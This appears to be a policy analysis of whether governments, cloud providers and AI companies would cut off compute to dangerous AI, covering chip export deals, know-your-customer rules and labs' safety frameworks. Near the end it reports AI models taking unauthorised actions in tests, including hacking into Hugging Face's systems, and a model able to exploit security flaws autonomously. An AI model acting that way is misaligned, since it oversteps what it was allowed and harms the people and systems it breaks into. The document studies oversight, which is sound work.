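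There is also good evidence that the government considered more than revenue. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell, though some of the remaining applications may still be pending. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from China. Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same 25% on Blackwell sales, so the government could probably have earned more by allowing them.

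The critics are therefore right that the government put a price on some sales it had previously blocked, but it did not do so for all of them. The revenue gives the Treasury little incentive to approve sales, since $2 billion is about 0.04% of federal revenue. It may matter more to a president who can present the share as a personal success, or who wants the sales for other reasons, such as better relations with Beijing. Trump announced the H200 decision after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping.

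### Would sales keep China dependent?

Defenders of the sales say that refusing also harms security. Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lutnick had been blunter in a July 2025 CNBC interview, saying the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

The argument is that developers who use Nvidia's chips write their software for those chips, which makes switching expensive, and that money Chinese companies spend on Nvidia's chips doesn't go to Huawei, which then has less to invest in better ones. The United States would then keep some power over Chinese AI, because it could threaten to stop supplying the chips.

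The second step looks weak in the short run because a memory shortage keeps Huawei from meeting demand. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, each H200 adds to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. H200 sales could still slow Huawei over a longer period, since investors are less willing to fund new factories if American chips may take the customers.

Chinese officials apparently agree with the defenders that large purchases would make Chinese companies dependent, since otherwise they would have less reason to limit purchases. But that belief also stops them from allowing purchases on the scale that dependence would require, which undermines another part of the defenders' case. Sales in the best quarter were $2.4 billion, about a tenth of what a market worth $100 billion a year would bring in over three months, so the theory has hardly been tested.

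The policy's reversals probably gave Chinese companies more reason to look for substitutes, even while they can still buy American chips. The H20 went from legal to blocked to legal within months, and a Chinese company that builds its products around the H200 has to allow for another change. MERICS says the general uncertainty benefits Chinese chipmakers.

A complete ban would also leave Chinese companies no choice but to buy domestic chips, so critics of the sales cannot claim that it would leave China's chip industry where it is. The disagreement is partly about timing. Sales give China more compute now than a ban would, but they may slow Huawei later. The effect on compute now is much easier to establish, because a developer benefits from an extra chip immediately.

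The third step, keeping the power to threaten a cut-off, requires a government that would carry it out. A cut-off would stop only new supplies, and a government that relied on the tariff would also lose that income. The revenue share therefore weakens the leverage that the sales are supposed to create.

### Chips for the Gulf

The Gulf states are partners of the United States and large investors in it, so Washington has less reason to refuse them chips on grounds of rivalry. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a very large data centre campus in the Emirates. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips,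 subject to security and reporting conditions. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia may not sell to China.

The New York Times reported in September 2025 that MGX, an Emirati investment firm, had made an investment using $2 billion of a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company that the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff helped to found. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. The White House agreed to the chip sales about two weeks after the investment became public. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, and the White House denied a connection.

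In early 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that, days before Trump took office, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Trump said he had not known about the deal and that his family handled the business. The White House said he takes no part in business deals that bear on his official duties.

These reports point to a gap in treating the state as a single controller, though they do not show that private income influenced the licences. If an official's family earns money from a buyer, that income raises the official's g even though the Treasury never receives it. The official's s is also far smaller than the country's, because one household bears almost none of the harm from a national disaster.

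### Congress and military rivalry

Members of Congress have less to gain from the revenue share than the president who negotiated it, and some in both parties have tried to limit the sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence figures in November 2026 under powers in the export control statute. His committee says that in some applications Nvidia proposed to sell through companies that may be fronts for smuggling. Also in November, senior Democrats opened an investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Gooding reports in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* that after Teter's testimony, Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called for stronger export controls.

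This oversight came late, because the public learned the totals only after BIS had spent about six months approving the chips and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth. Two days before Mast published the figures, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping, so the publication cannot have caused the halt.

A law would bind the administration more firmly. In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill. But the headline of The Washington Sun's report, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, shows how much the controls depended on the president, whose licences they would restrict. He can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

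Military rivalry is a stronger reason to refuse. If Chinese forces used AI against the United States, most of the harm that matters to Washington would fall on the United States. In the example with a 25% share, raising s from a quarter to one lowers the threshold for refusing from 1.6% to 0.4%. Military rivalry is probably why the government still refuses to allow Blackwell sales to China, even at a price that Nvidia says it would pay.

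### Which states would give up the income?

A state's size matters as much as its rivals do when the harm would fall on the whole world. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so it is reasonable to guess that it would bear a quarter of the losses from a global disaster. The Emirates have about 0.5%. If each government had the same $2 billion at stake and counted only its own losses, the United States would gain by refusing if the yearly chance of disaster were above 1.6%, and the Emirates only if it were above 80%. Governments that host Gulf data centres could cut the power once the centres are running, but they would have little selfish reason to do so for most global dangers.

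The United States could also gain a larger share of AI income than the tariff gives it. Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about having the government take a stake in Nvidia, according to Cameron. Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter ending in October. A 10% stake would entitle the government to $6.5 billion of that, more than ten times the revenue from a 25% tariff on the quarter's licensed sales to China.

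Most of that profit comes from customers outside China, including the American companies that build the most capable models. Competition with China gives the US government a reason to keep those companies supplied even when their AI looks dangerous. If it owned part of Nvidia, it would also lose money when those companies bought fewer chips.

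## Would a cloud provider cut off a customer it earns from or part-owns?

Cloud providers can stop an AI within hours, and they know more than chip sellers about how their customers use chips. But they have a financial reason to keep large customers, who pay rent for years, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google each own part of an AI company that rents from them. To make a provider refuse a customer it would rather keep, governments can copy the know-your-customer (KYC) rules of banking, which oblige banks to identify their customers and to refuse or report some of them. They can also extend export controls to remote access, which means using chips in a data centre elsewhere over a network.

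### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Egan and Heim set out the KYC idea in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US government would set a compute threshold that only developers of the most advanced models reach, and would adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would verify who is behind each account above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also ask other countries to adopt the scheme, since developers could otherwise rent abroad. Egan and Heim see an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's compute or suspend the account at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip.

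*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' weights and data from theft. As a record keeper, it logs how much compute each customer uses, which helps investigators after an incident. As a verifier, it checks who a customer is and whether the customer's reports to a regulator match its use. As an enforcer, it cuts off customers that break the rules, refuses to run an unlicensed model, or disables an AI that spreads like a computer worm.

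The first three roles require some staff and equipment, and good security may attract customers, but enforcement means losing a customer. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers with airlines, which must check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some of them. The comparison works well for the checks but less well for the refusals, because an airline that turns a passenger away loses one fare, while a cloud provider that cuts off a customer could lose billions of dollars.

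### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

Providers already have much of the information that these roles require. Their bills show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, which is enough to put a ceiling on the compute it used:

maximum compute = number of chips × time × peak operations per second of each chip

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A customer that rented 32,000 of them for 90 days therefore can't have used more than about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips rarely work at their peak for long, so a provider that also records how busy they are might lower its estimate to 10²⁶ FLOP.

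The pattern of use helps distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange data mostly with one another. Chips that run a finished model exchange more data with users and are busiest when those users are awake.

According to Heim and colleagues, a provider currently needs direct access to a customer's code and data to check more detailed facts, such as what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

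A provider can measure the size of a training run but not how dangerous the result will be. It therefore has little direct evidence about p, the term in the denial condition for the yearly chance of serious harm. A provider that wants to keep the customer can truthfully say it has seen no sign of danger. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules work best when someone else has already decided which customers or workloads to refuse.

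Customers can also disguise their use. If a developer divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally among four providers, each would see only 2.5 × 10²⁵. An authority with all four providers' records could add up the total, which is a good reason to make providers report large customers even when they see nothing suspicious. Splitting a run also slows it down, because the chips have to exchange data over long distances.

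### The proposal of January 2024

BIS proposed KYC rules for US cloud companies in January 2024. The companies would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, verify their identities, and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department, within 15 days, when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could then have restricted or banned the accounts of particular foreign customers or countries.

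The proposal would have required little from providers beyond information, since the government would have decided which customers to refuse. It did not cover American customers, so it would not have affected Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI or Amazon's with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the record-keeping to domestic customers at the frontier of AI.

BIS does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026. The duty to report training runs came from a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty to identify customers came from an order Trump himself signed in January 2021, so BIS could probably still complete that part.

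### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it was barred from buying. BIS concluded in 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies with a parent based in one of these places. Officials decide on applications case by case, as they do for the H200.

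Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold is equal to

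12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the threshold is around 330 chips.

In 90 days of steady use, 758 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a fortieth of what the largest training runs need but still useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A data centre just below the threshold could provide that much compute in five months. It could also hold about 20 copies of a model as large as GLM-5.5.

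The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work over a network. A Chinese company might therefore rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one very large model, but well for inference and small experiments.

### What a supplier has to know

The data centre requirement applies to a chip seller only if the seller has "knowledge" at the time of sale that the data centre will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. US export law defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer if a seller deliberately avoided finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who indirectly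 owns them. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, whatever the seller knows about how the chips will be used. Buyers based in the United States, or with a parent company there, are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Under these provisions, sellers benefit less from ignorance than they did in the Megaspeed affair. They still benefit somewhat, because a seller that asks reasonable questions and gets convincing lies probably doesn't have knowledge in the legal sense.

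The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre's chips were bought for other customers and it later starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the purchase. A cloud provider therefore can't rely on the seller's checks.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable, so it is unclear whether BIS could also punish operators for business it had long treated as lawful.

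Losing access to future chips would hurt some operators much more than others. Suppose a data centre company earns $100 million a year in profit from a Chinese customer and expects to make $1 billion from chips it plans to buy. It gains by dropping the customer if the chance of getting caught serving it is above 10% a year. If the company expects only $50 million from future chips, this threat won't change its decision even if detection is certain. An operator loses the least if it has finished building or can fill its next hall with Huawei chips.

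### What the rule leaves out

BIS regards "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos for users, as less of a security threat and doesn't require a licence for them. But a company such as ByteDance needs chips for both recommendations and large language models, and the same chips can do either job. The provider would have to find out which job the chips are doing, and it can't tell from billing records alone.

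Data centres inside the United States are a larger omission. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export controls on chips don't apply because nobody exports the chips, so the United States currently restricts Malaysian data centre operators more strictly than its own. The 2024 proposal would at least have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs to the government.

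The US government gave up little income by adopting the rule, because its 25% share applies to H200s bound for China, not to chips that go directly from Asian factories to Malaysia. If Chinese companies can no longer rent abroad, some may buy more of the chips on which the government takes a share. No evidence shows that officials intended this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and gives national security as the reason.

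When chips are sold to China, Washington relies on the buyers to turn away barred customers. The January 2026 licence rule in the Federal Register requires each recipient of H200s to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that keep barred organisations from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company would have to refuse customers such as Chinese military suppliers because a foreign government objects to them. It would bear almost none of the harm that Washington fears, and its own government might punish it for refusing them.

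### How suppliers reacted

Many suppliers changed their behaviour within days. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers warned neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would get no chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies. This is stricter than both the law, which allows up to 758 H100s, and Nvidia's earlier policy, which allowed a customer to rent out up to half its chips to Chinese firms.

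According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

The suppliers give up much less than that, because they can rent the same chips to someone else. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips came up for sale, that Asian data centres began seeking American customers, and that rental prices for the B300 fell about 7% in a month. If suppliers found new customers for all $12.58 billion of business at 7% less, they would lose about $0.9 billion. Some will lose more, because a data centre left half-built for lack of a loan earns nothing.

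The episode is good evidence that a legal threat can make suppliers refuse profitable customers when other customers are waiting. It is too early to say how long the effect will last. Suppliers have most reason to be careful when a rule is new and no one yet knows how strictly BIS will enforce it or how readily BIS will grant licences.

### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have been subject to know-your-customer (KYC) rules for decades, and their record shows how such rules work when a company would profit from ignoring them. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to maintain proper controls and conspiring to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said that three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and that the bank had left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over about six years. Executives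 had held the compliance budget flat while profits and risks grew.

TD's fees from the criminals were probably tiny beside the penalty. It gained more by spending too little on checks for every customer. The bank expected to spend about $500 million on repairing its controls in 2025. Saving that much in each of the six years would have totaled $3 billion, the same as the penalty, so it would have been worthwhile unless the bank was certain to get caught. The true saving was probably smaller, because repairs cost more than routine upkeep. Regulators also capped the size of TD's US retail business, which, like a ban on future chip purchases, is costly for a company that hopes to grow.

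The checks seem to stop little illicit money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion worldwide in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of illicit flows, probably around 0.2%. Seizures are an incomplete measure of success because they leave out money that criminals never tried to bank and crimes they gave up because they couldn't hide the proceeds.

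A field experiment gives more direct evidence about the people who do the checking. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent thousands of emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking them to set up anonymous companies. International standards require such firms to identify the real owner, but almost half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Mentioning the rules and penalties made no difference, but demands for certified documents fell sharply when the emails offered extra money for confidentiality. A cloud provider might likewise check less carefully when a customer offers to pay above the market rate.

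Compute should be easier to police than money in one important respect, because so few customers rent tens of thousands of chips that an official could examine each one. US banks, money transmitters, casinos and other financial institutions file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, and investigators can't follow up most of them. Compute loses this advantage when customers need only a few dozen chips, because they are more like ordinary bank customers.

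Banks also refuse too many customers. When a group of customers brings little profit and some risk of a fine, a bank may close all their accounts without assessing each one, as has happened to charities that work in war zones and firms that send migrants' wages home. The chip sellers' refusal to supply any neocloud with Chinese customers looks similar, since checking whether a neocloud stays below 758 H100s costs money and a complete refusal is simpler. Large customers create the opposite incentive, because a single account is worth defending and can bring in enough money to pay for a great deal of legal advice.

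### Providers that own part of their customers

In a January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three providers had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships. In return they received shares or rights to future revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exert control. The AI companies also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, so that money returned to the provider as sales.

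The sums have since grown much larger. The table lists some agreements that the companies announced or the press reported, with dates because the terms change often.

| Supplier | Investment in AI companies | What the AI companies agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion (October 2025); up to $5 billion in Anthropic (November 2025) | $250 billion of cloud services for OpenAI; $30 billion for Anthropic |
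| Amazon | $8 billion in Anthropic (by November 2024); up to $50 billion in OpenAI (February 2026) | $38 billion of cloud services for OpenAI over seven years (November 2025), later enlarged |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic (early 2025) | Access for Anthropic to as many as one million of Google's own AI chips (October 2025) |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion in Anthropic (November 2025); $30 billion in OpenAI (February 2026) | Nvidia's chips, mostly through cloud providers |

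Cloud providers can depend heavily on one customer. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in future business that Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for. Smaller providers can be even more dependent. CoreWeave, a neocloud that has borrowed heavily to buy chips, got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. A company in that position might go bankrupt if it dropped its main customer, so the threat of a fine that would also bankrupt it gives it little extra reason to refuse that customer service.

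### What a cut-off would cost

As a rough calculation, suppose a provider receives $25 billion a year from an AI company, about half of what OpenAI was committed to spend on compute in 2026, and owns $135 billion of its shares. If the provider cuts the company off and rents the chips to others at 7% less, it loses $1.75 billion a year in rent. If the cut-off also halves the value of the shares, it loses another $67.5 billion. At a 10% rate of return, that is equivalent to $6.75 billion a year, for a total loss of $8.5 billion a year.

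The other numbers come from the earlier worked case: $1 trillion of harm, of which the provider bears 5%, and a 50% chance that the customer gets replacement compute elsewhere.

| Provider's position | Forgone gain per year | Yearly chance of disaster above which it gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| It owns no shares in the customer | $1.75 billion | 7% |
| It owns shares that would keep their value after a disaster | $8.5 billion | 34% |
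| It owns shares that a disaster would make worthless | $8.5 billion | 7% |

In the last row, the shares give the provider a reason to refuse as well as a reason to supply. If it keeps supplying, a disaster would cost it the whole $135 billion. If it refuses, a disaster is half as likely and would cost it only the remaining $67.5 billion. Part-ownership therefore need not make a provider more reckless about accidents that would ruin the company it part-owns, but it does make the provider less willing to act on harms that nobody would trace to that company or that would not reduce its profits.

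The 7% discount is optimistic for a customer this large. B300 prices fell that much after thousands of chips came on the market, but OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the provider had to rent out the chips for 30% less, it would lose $7.5 billion a year. Even if it owned no shares in the customer, it would then gain by refusing only if the yearly chance of disaster were above 30%. Dropping the largest customer could therefore be expensive even during a chip shortage, when dropping a small one would be cheap.

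But a refusal would also do more to restrain a large customer, because few other providers could take on one the size of OpenAI at short notice. OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced this risk by renting from several providers. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be first in line to supply OpenAI's compute.

A cloud provider that part-owns an AI company may also have reasons to keep running the company's AI after cutting the company off. Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and builds them into its own software. If it closed OpenAI's account for safety reasons, it would still have to decide whether to stop offering the same models to its own customers.

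When Google and Meta train their own models, provider and customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not escape the rules by classifying its compute as internal. Applying the rules to internal compute would close a legal loophole, but a company that reports on itself would still have a strong incentive to resolve doubtful cases in its own favor.

### Cut-offs that have happened

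Cloud providers do cut customers off. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees had already been protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft's review had relied on the company's own business records, not the customer's content. This suggests that providers can enforce some rules without reading customers' data.

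The refusal seems to have cost Microsoft little, since it kept its other business with the Israeli military. The refusal probably did not stop the surveillance either. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

Amazon made a similar decision in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, when it stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters. Amazon had already sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about five weeks until it found another host. Parler was a small customer, and Amazon faced intense public pressure.

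Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of legal risk in July 2025, soon after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A provider that operates in many countries may face penalties for refusing a customer as well as for supplying one. In the denial condition, a penalty for refusing adds to the gain the provider gives up.

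In the most recent case, in Malaysia, the data centre operator DayOne is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a unit of Megaspeed that had rented 18 megawatts of capacity, according to Reuters' *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report. That capacity could power at most about 14,000 H100s. At an assumed rent of $150 per kilowatt a month, DayOne would lose about $32 million a year until it found another tenant.

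DayOne told its lenders about the decision soon after the United States had put Megaspeed on the Entity List, although newspapers had reported on the government's suspicions for about a year. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) adds that DayOne has put its planned stock market listing on hold. The lenders may have mattered as much as the law, because a company that needs to raise money can lose far more by keeping a tenant under sanctions than it earns in rent.

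In all four cases, someone outside the provider prompted it to act, and the customer was probably small compared with the provider's other interests. No cloud provider appears to have cut off a leading AI developer because its AI was dangerous. That is weak evidence about what a provider would do in an emergency, since none has faced a clear demand to do so. But the calculations above suggest that a provider would need stronger evidence of danger, or a larger penalty, to cut off such a developer than providers needed in any of these cases.

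### Cutting off a competitor

A provider can also be too willing to refuse compute. Suppose it earns $2 billion a year renting chips to an AI company that competes with its own laboratory, and the laboratory would gain $3 billion a year if the competitor lost its compute. The provider would then gain a net $1 billion a year by cutting the customer off, which gives it a motive to exaggerate the danger.

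FTC staff warned that the partnerships could limit other companies' access to compute and make it harder for AI companies to change providers. They also found that the partnerships can give providers sensitive technical and business information about the AI companies. KYC rules would worsen this problem, because a provider that monitors workloads for safety also learns when a competitor starts a large training run.

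AI companies have already refused customers for competitive reasons, though the clearest case involved access to a model, not chips. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes programming software. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of compute. Windsurf's chief executive said it got less than five days' notice. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

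Outsiders may struggle to tell a safety decision from a commercial one. When Parler sued Amazon, it argued that Amazon had acted to help Twitter, a larger customer and Parler's competitor. The judge found little evidence of this and refused to order Amazon to restore the service. A useful test is whether a provider applies the same standard to itself. If Google refused to run a competitor's model because of a certain capability but kept offering a Gemini model with the same capability, safety would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

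Measures that protect customers from unfair refusals can also weaken justified ones. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to let customers leave after at most two months' notice, and bans switching charges from January 2027. This makes it easier for an AI company to move when its provider treats it unfairly, but it also helps a developer that was refused for good reason, which raises r, the chance of finding replacement supply. A shared list of barred customers would reduce r, but it would also make a mistaken or self-interested refusal much more damaging, because the customer would have nowhere else to go.

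## Would an AI company withhold compute from its own model?

Whether an AI company would restrain its main product depends partly on what it has promised. The leading companies publish these promises in policies called safety frameworks, which describe the dangers that require them to add safeguards, delay or stop.

### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the company to delay in two situations. The requirement applies only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety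 measures and its own are weaker.

The policy requires no delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the case Anthropic most wants to prepare for. It also requires none when Anthropic can't tell how close its competitors are, which the company expects to happen often. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A compulsory delay for a company in the lead would therefore probably last a few months at most.

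Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. If their case for going ahead depends largely on the risks that other companies create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so their approval is a real check on the argument that stopping is pointless. But the board can change the policy without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first.

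The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates each model's capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to models with the top rating, Critical. OpenAI was supposed to halt development of such models until it did. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

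Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers Google DeepMind and sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. According to ConductAtlas, before Google releases such a model generally, it must write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the current version, finds the framework's governance section thin and its outside accountability limited.

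| Company | What it must hold back | Who decides | If a rival moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could automate AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all close rivals are careful | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | No duty to delay if the rival is careless |
| OpenAI | Release of a model rated High, and development of one rated Critical, until safeguards are adequate | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | It may relax its requirements, on stated conditions |
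| Google DeepMind | General release of a model at a critical capability level, until it has an approved safety case | A governance body inside the company | Its use of the framework may depend on what other developers do |

### How the stopping clauses changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had the company's strictest stopping clause. As GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The only exception was for an extreme emergency. The October 2024 version kept the commitment but added a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without proper ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

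In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment to pause. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In April Anthropic added that it might still pause when the policy doesn't require it, and it now promises to "strongly consider" doing so.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard such promises from any AI company as worthless. Under the rewrite, Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and for its most capable models it must sometimes have outsiders review the report. These duties make it harder for Anthropic to hide a danger, but they don't oblige it to stop. The old clause would have mattered most when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic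 says it removed the clause before such a situation arose.

The other two companies made similar changes. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred it from releasing a model that still posed a high risk after safeguards, and from further developing one that still posed a critical risk. It added the clause about rivals in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. Google's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing deployment or development, or taking other precautions, if safeguards weren't ready in time. In February 2025 Google added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

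California law gives these promises a little force. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that earns billions, that penalty is a very small F in the denial condition. It also applies only to what the company has chosen to promise, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less.

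### What the companies have held back

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have been its most expensive. Time reported that the company had finished training the first version by the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

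In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions during tests. Several OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work while product teams stopped developing new features. Most of the training had resumed by September, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

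The safeguards that followed may cost more than the pauses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. Research and training account for about half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026. If the overhead applied to all of that compute, it would cost about $5 billion a year. Leaving the same compute idle for two weeks would cost about $1 billion, and OpenAI paused only part of its training.

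OpenAI also slowed the development of a model called Astra, saying on 7 August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September it rated Astra Critical. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). OpenAI later released it with stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework called for a halt only until OpenAI had defined the safeguards such a model needs, and OpenAI decided when it had done so.

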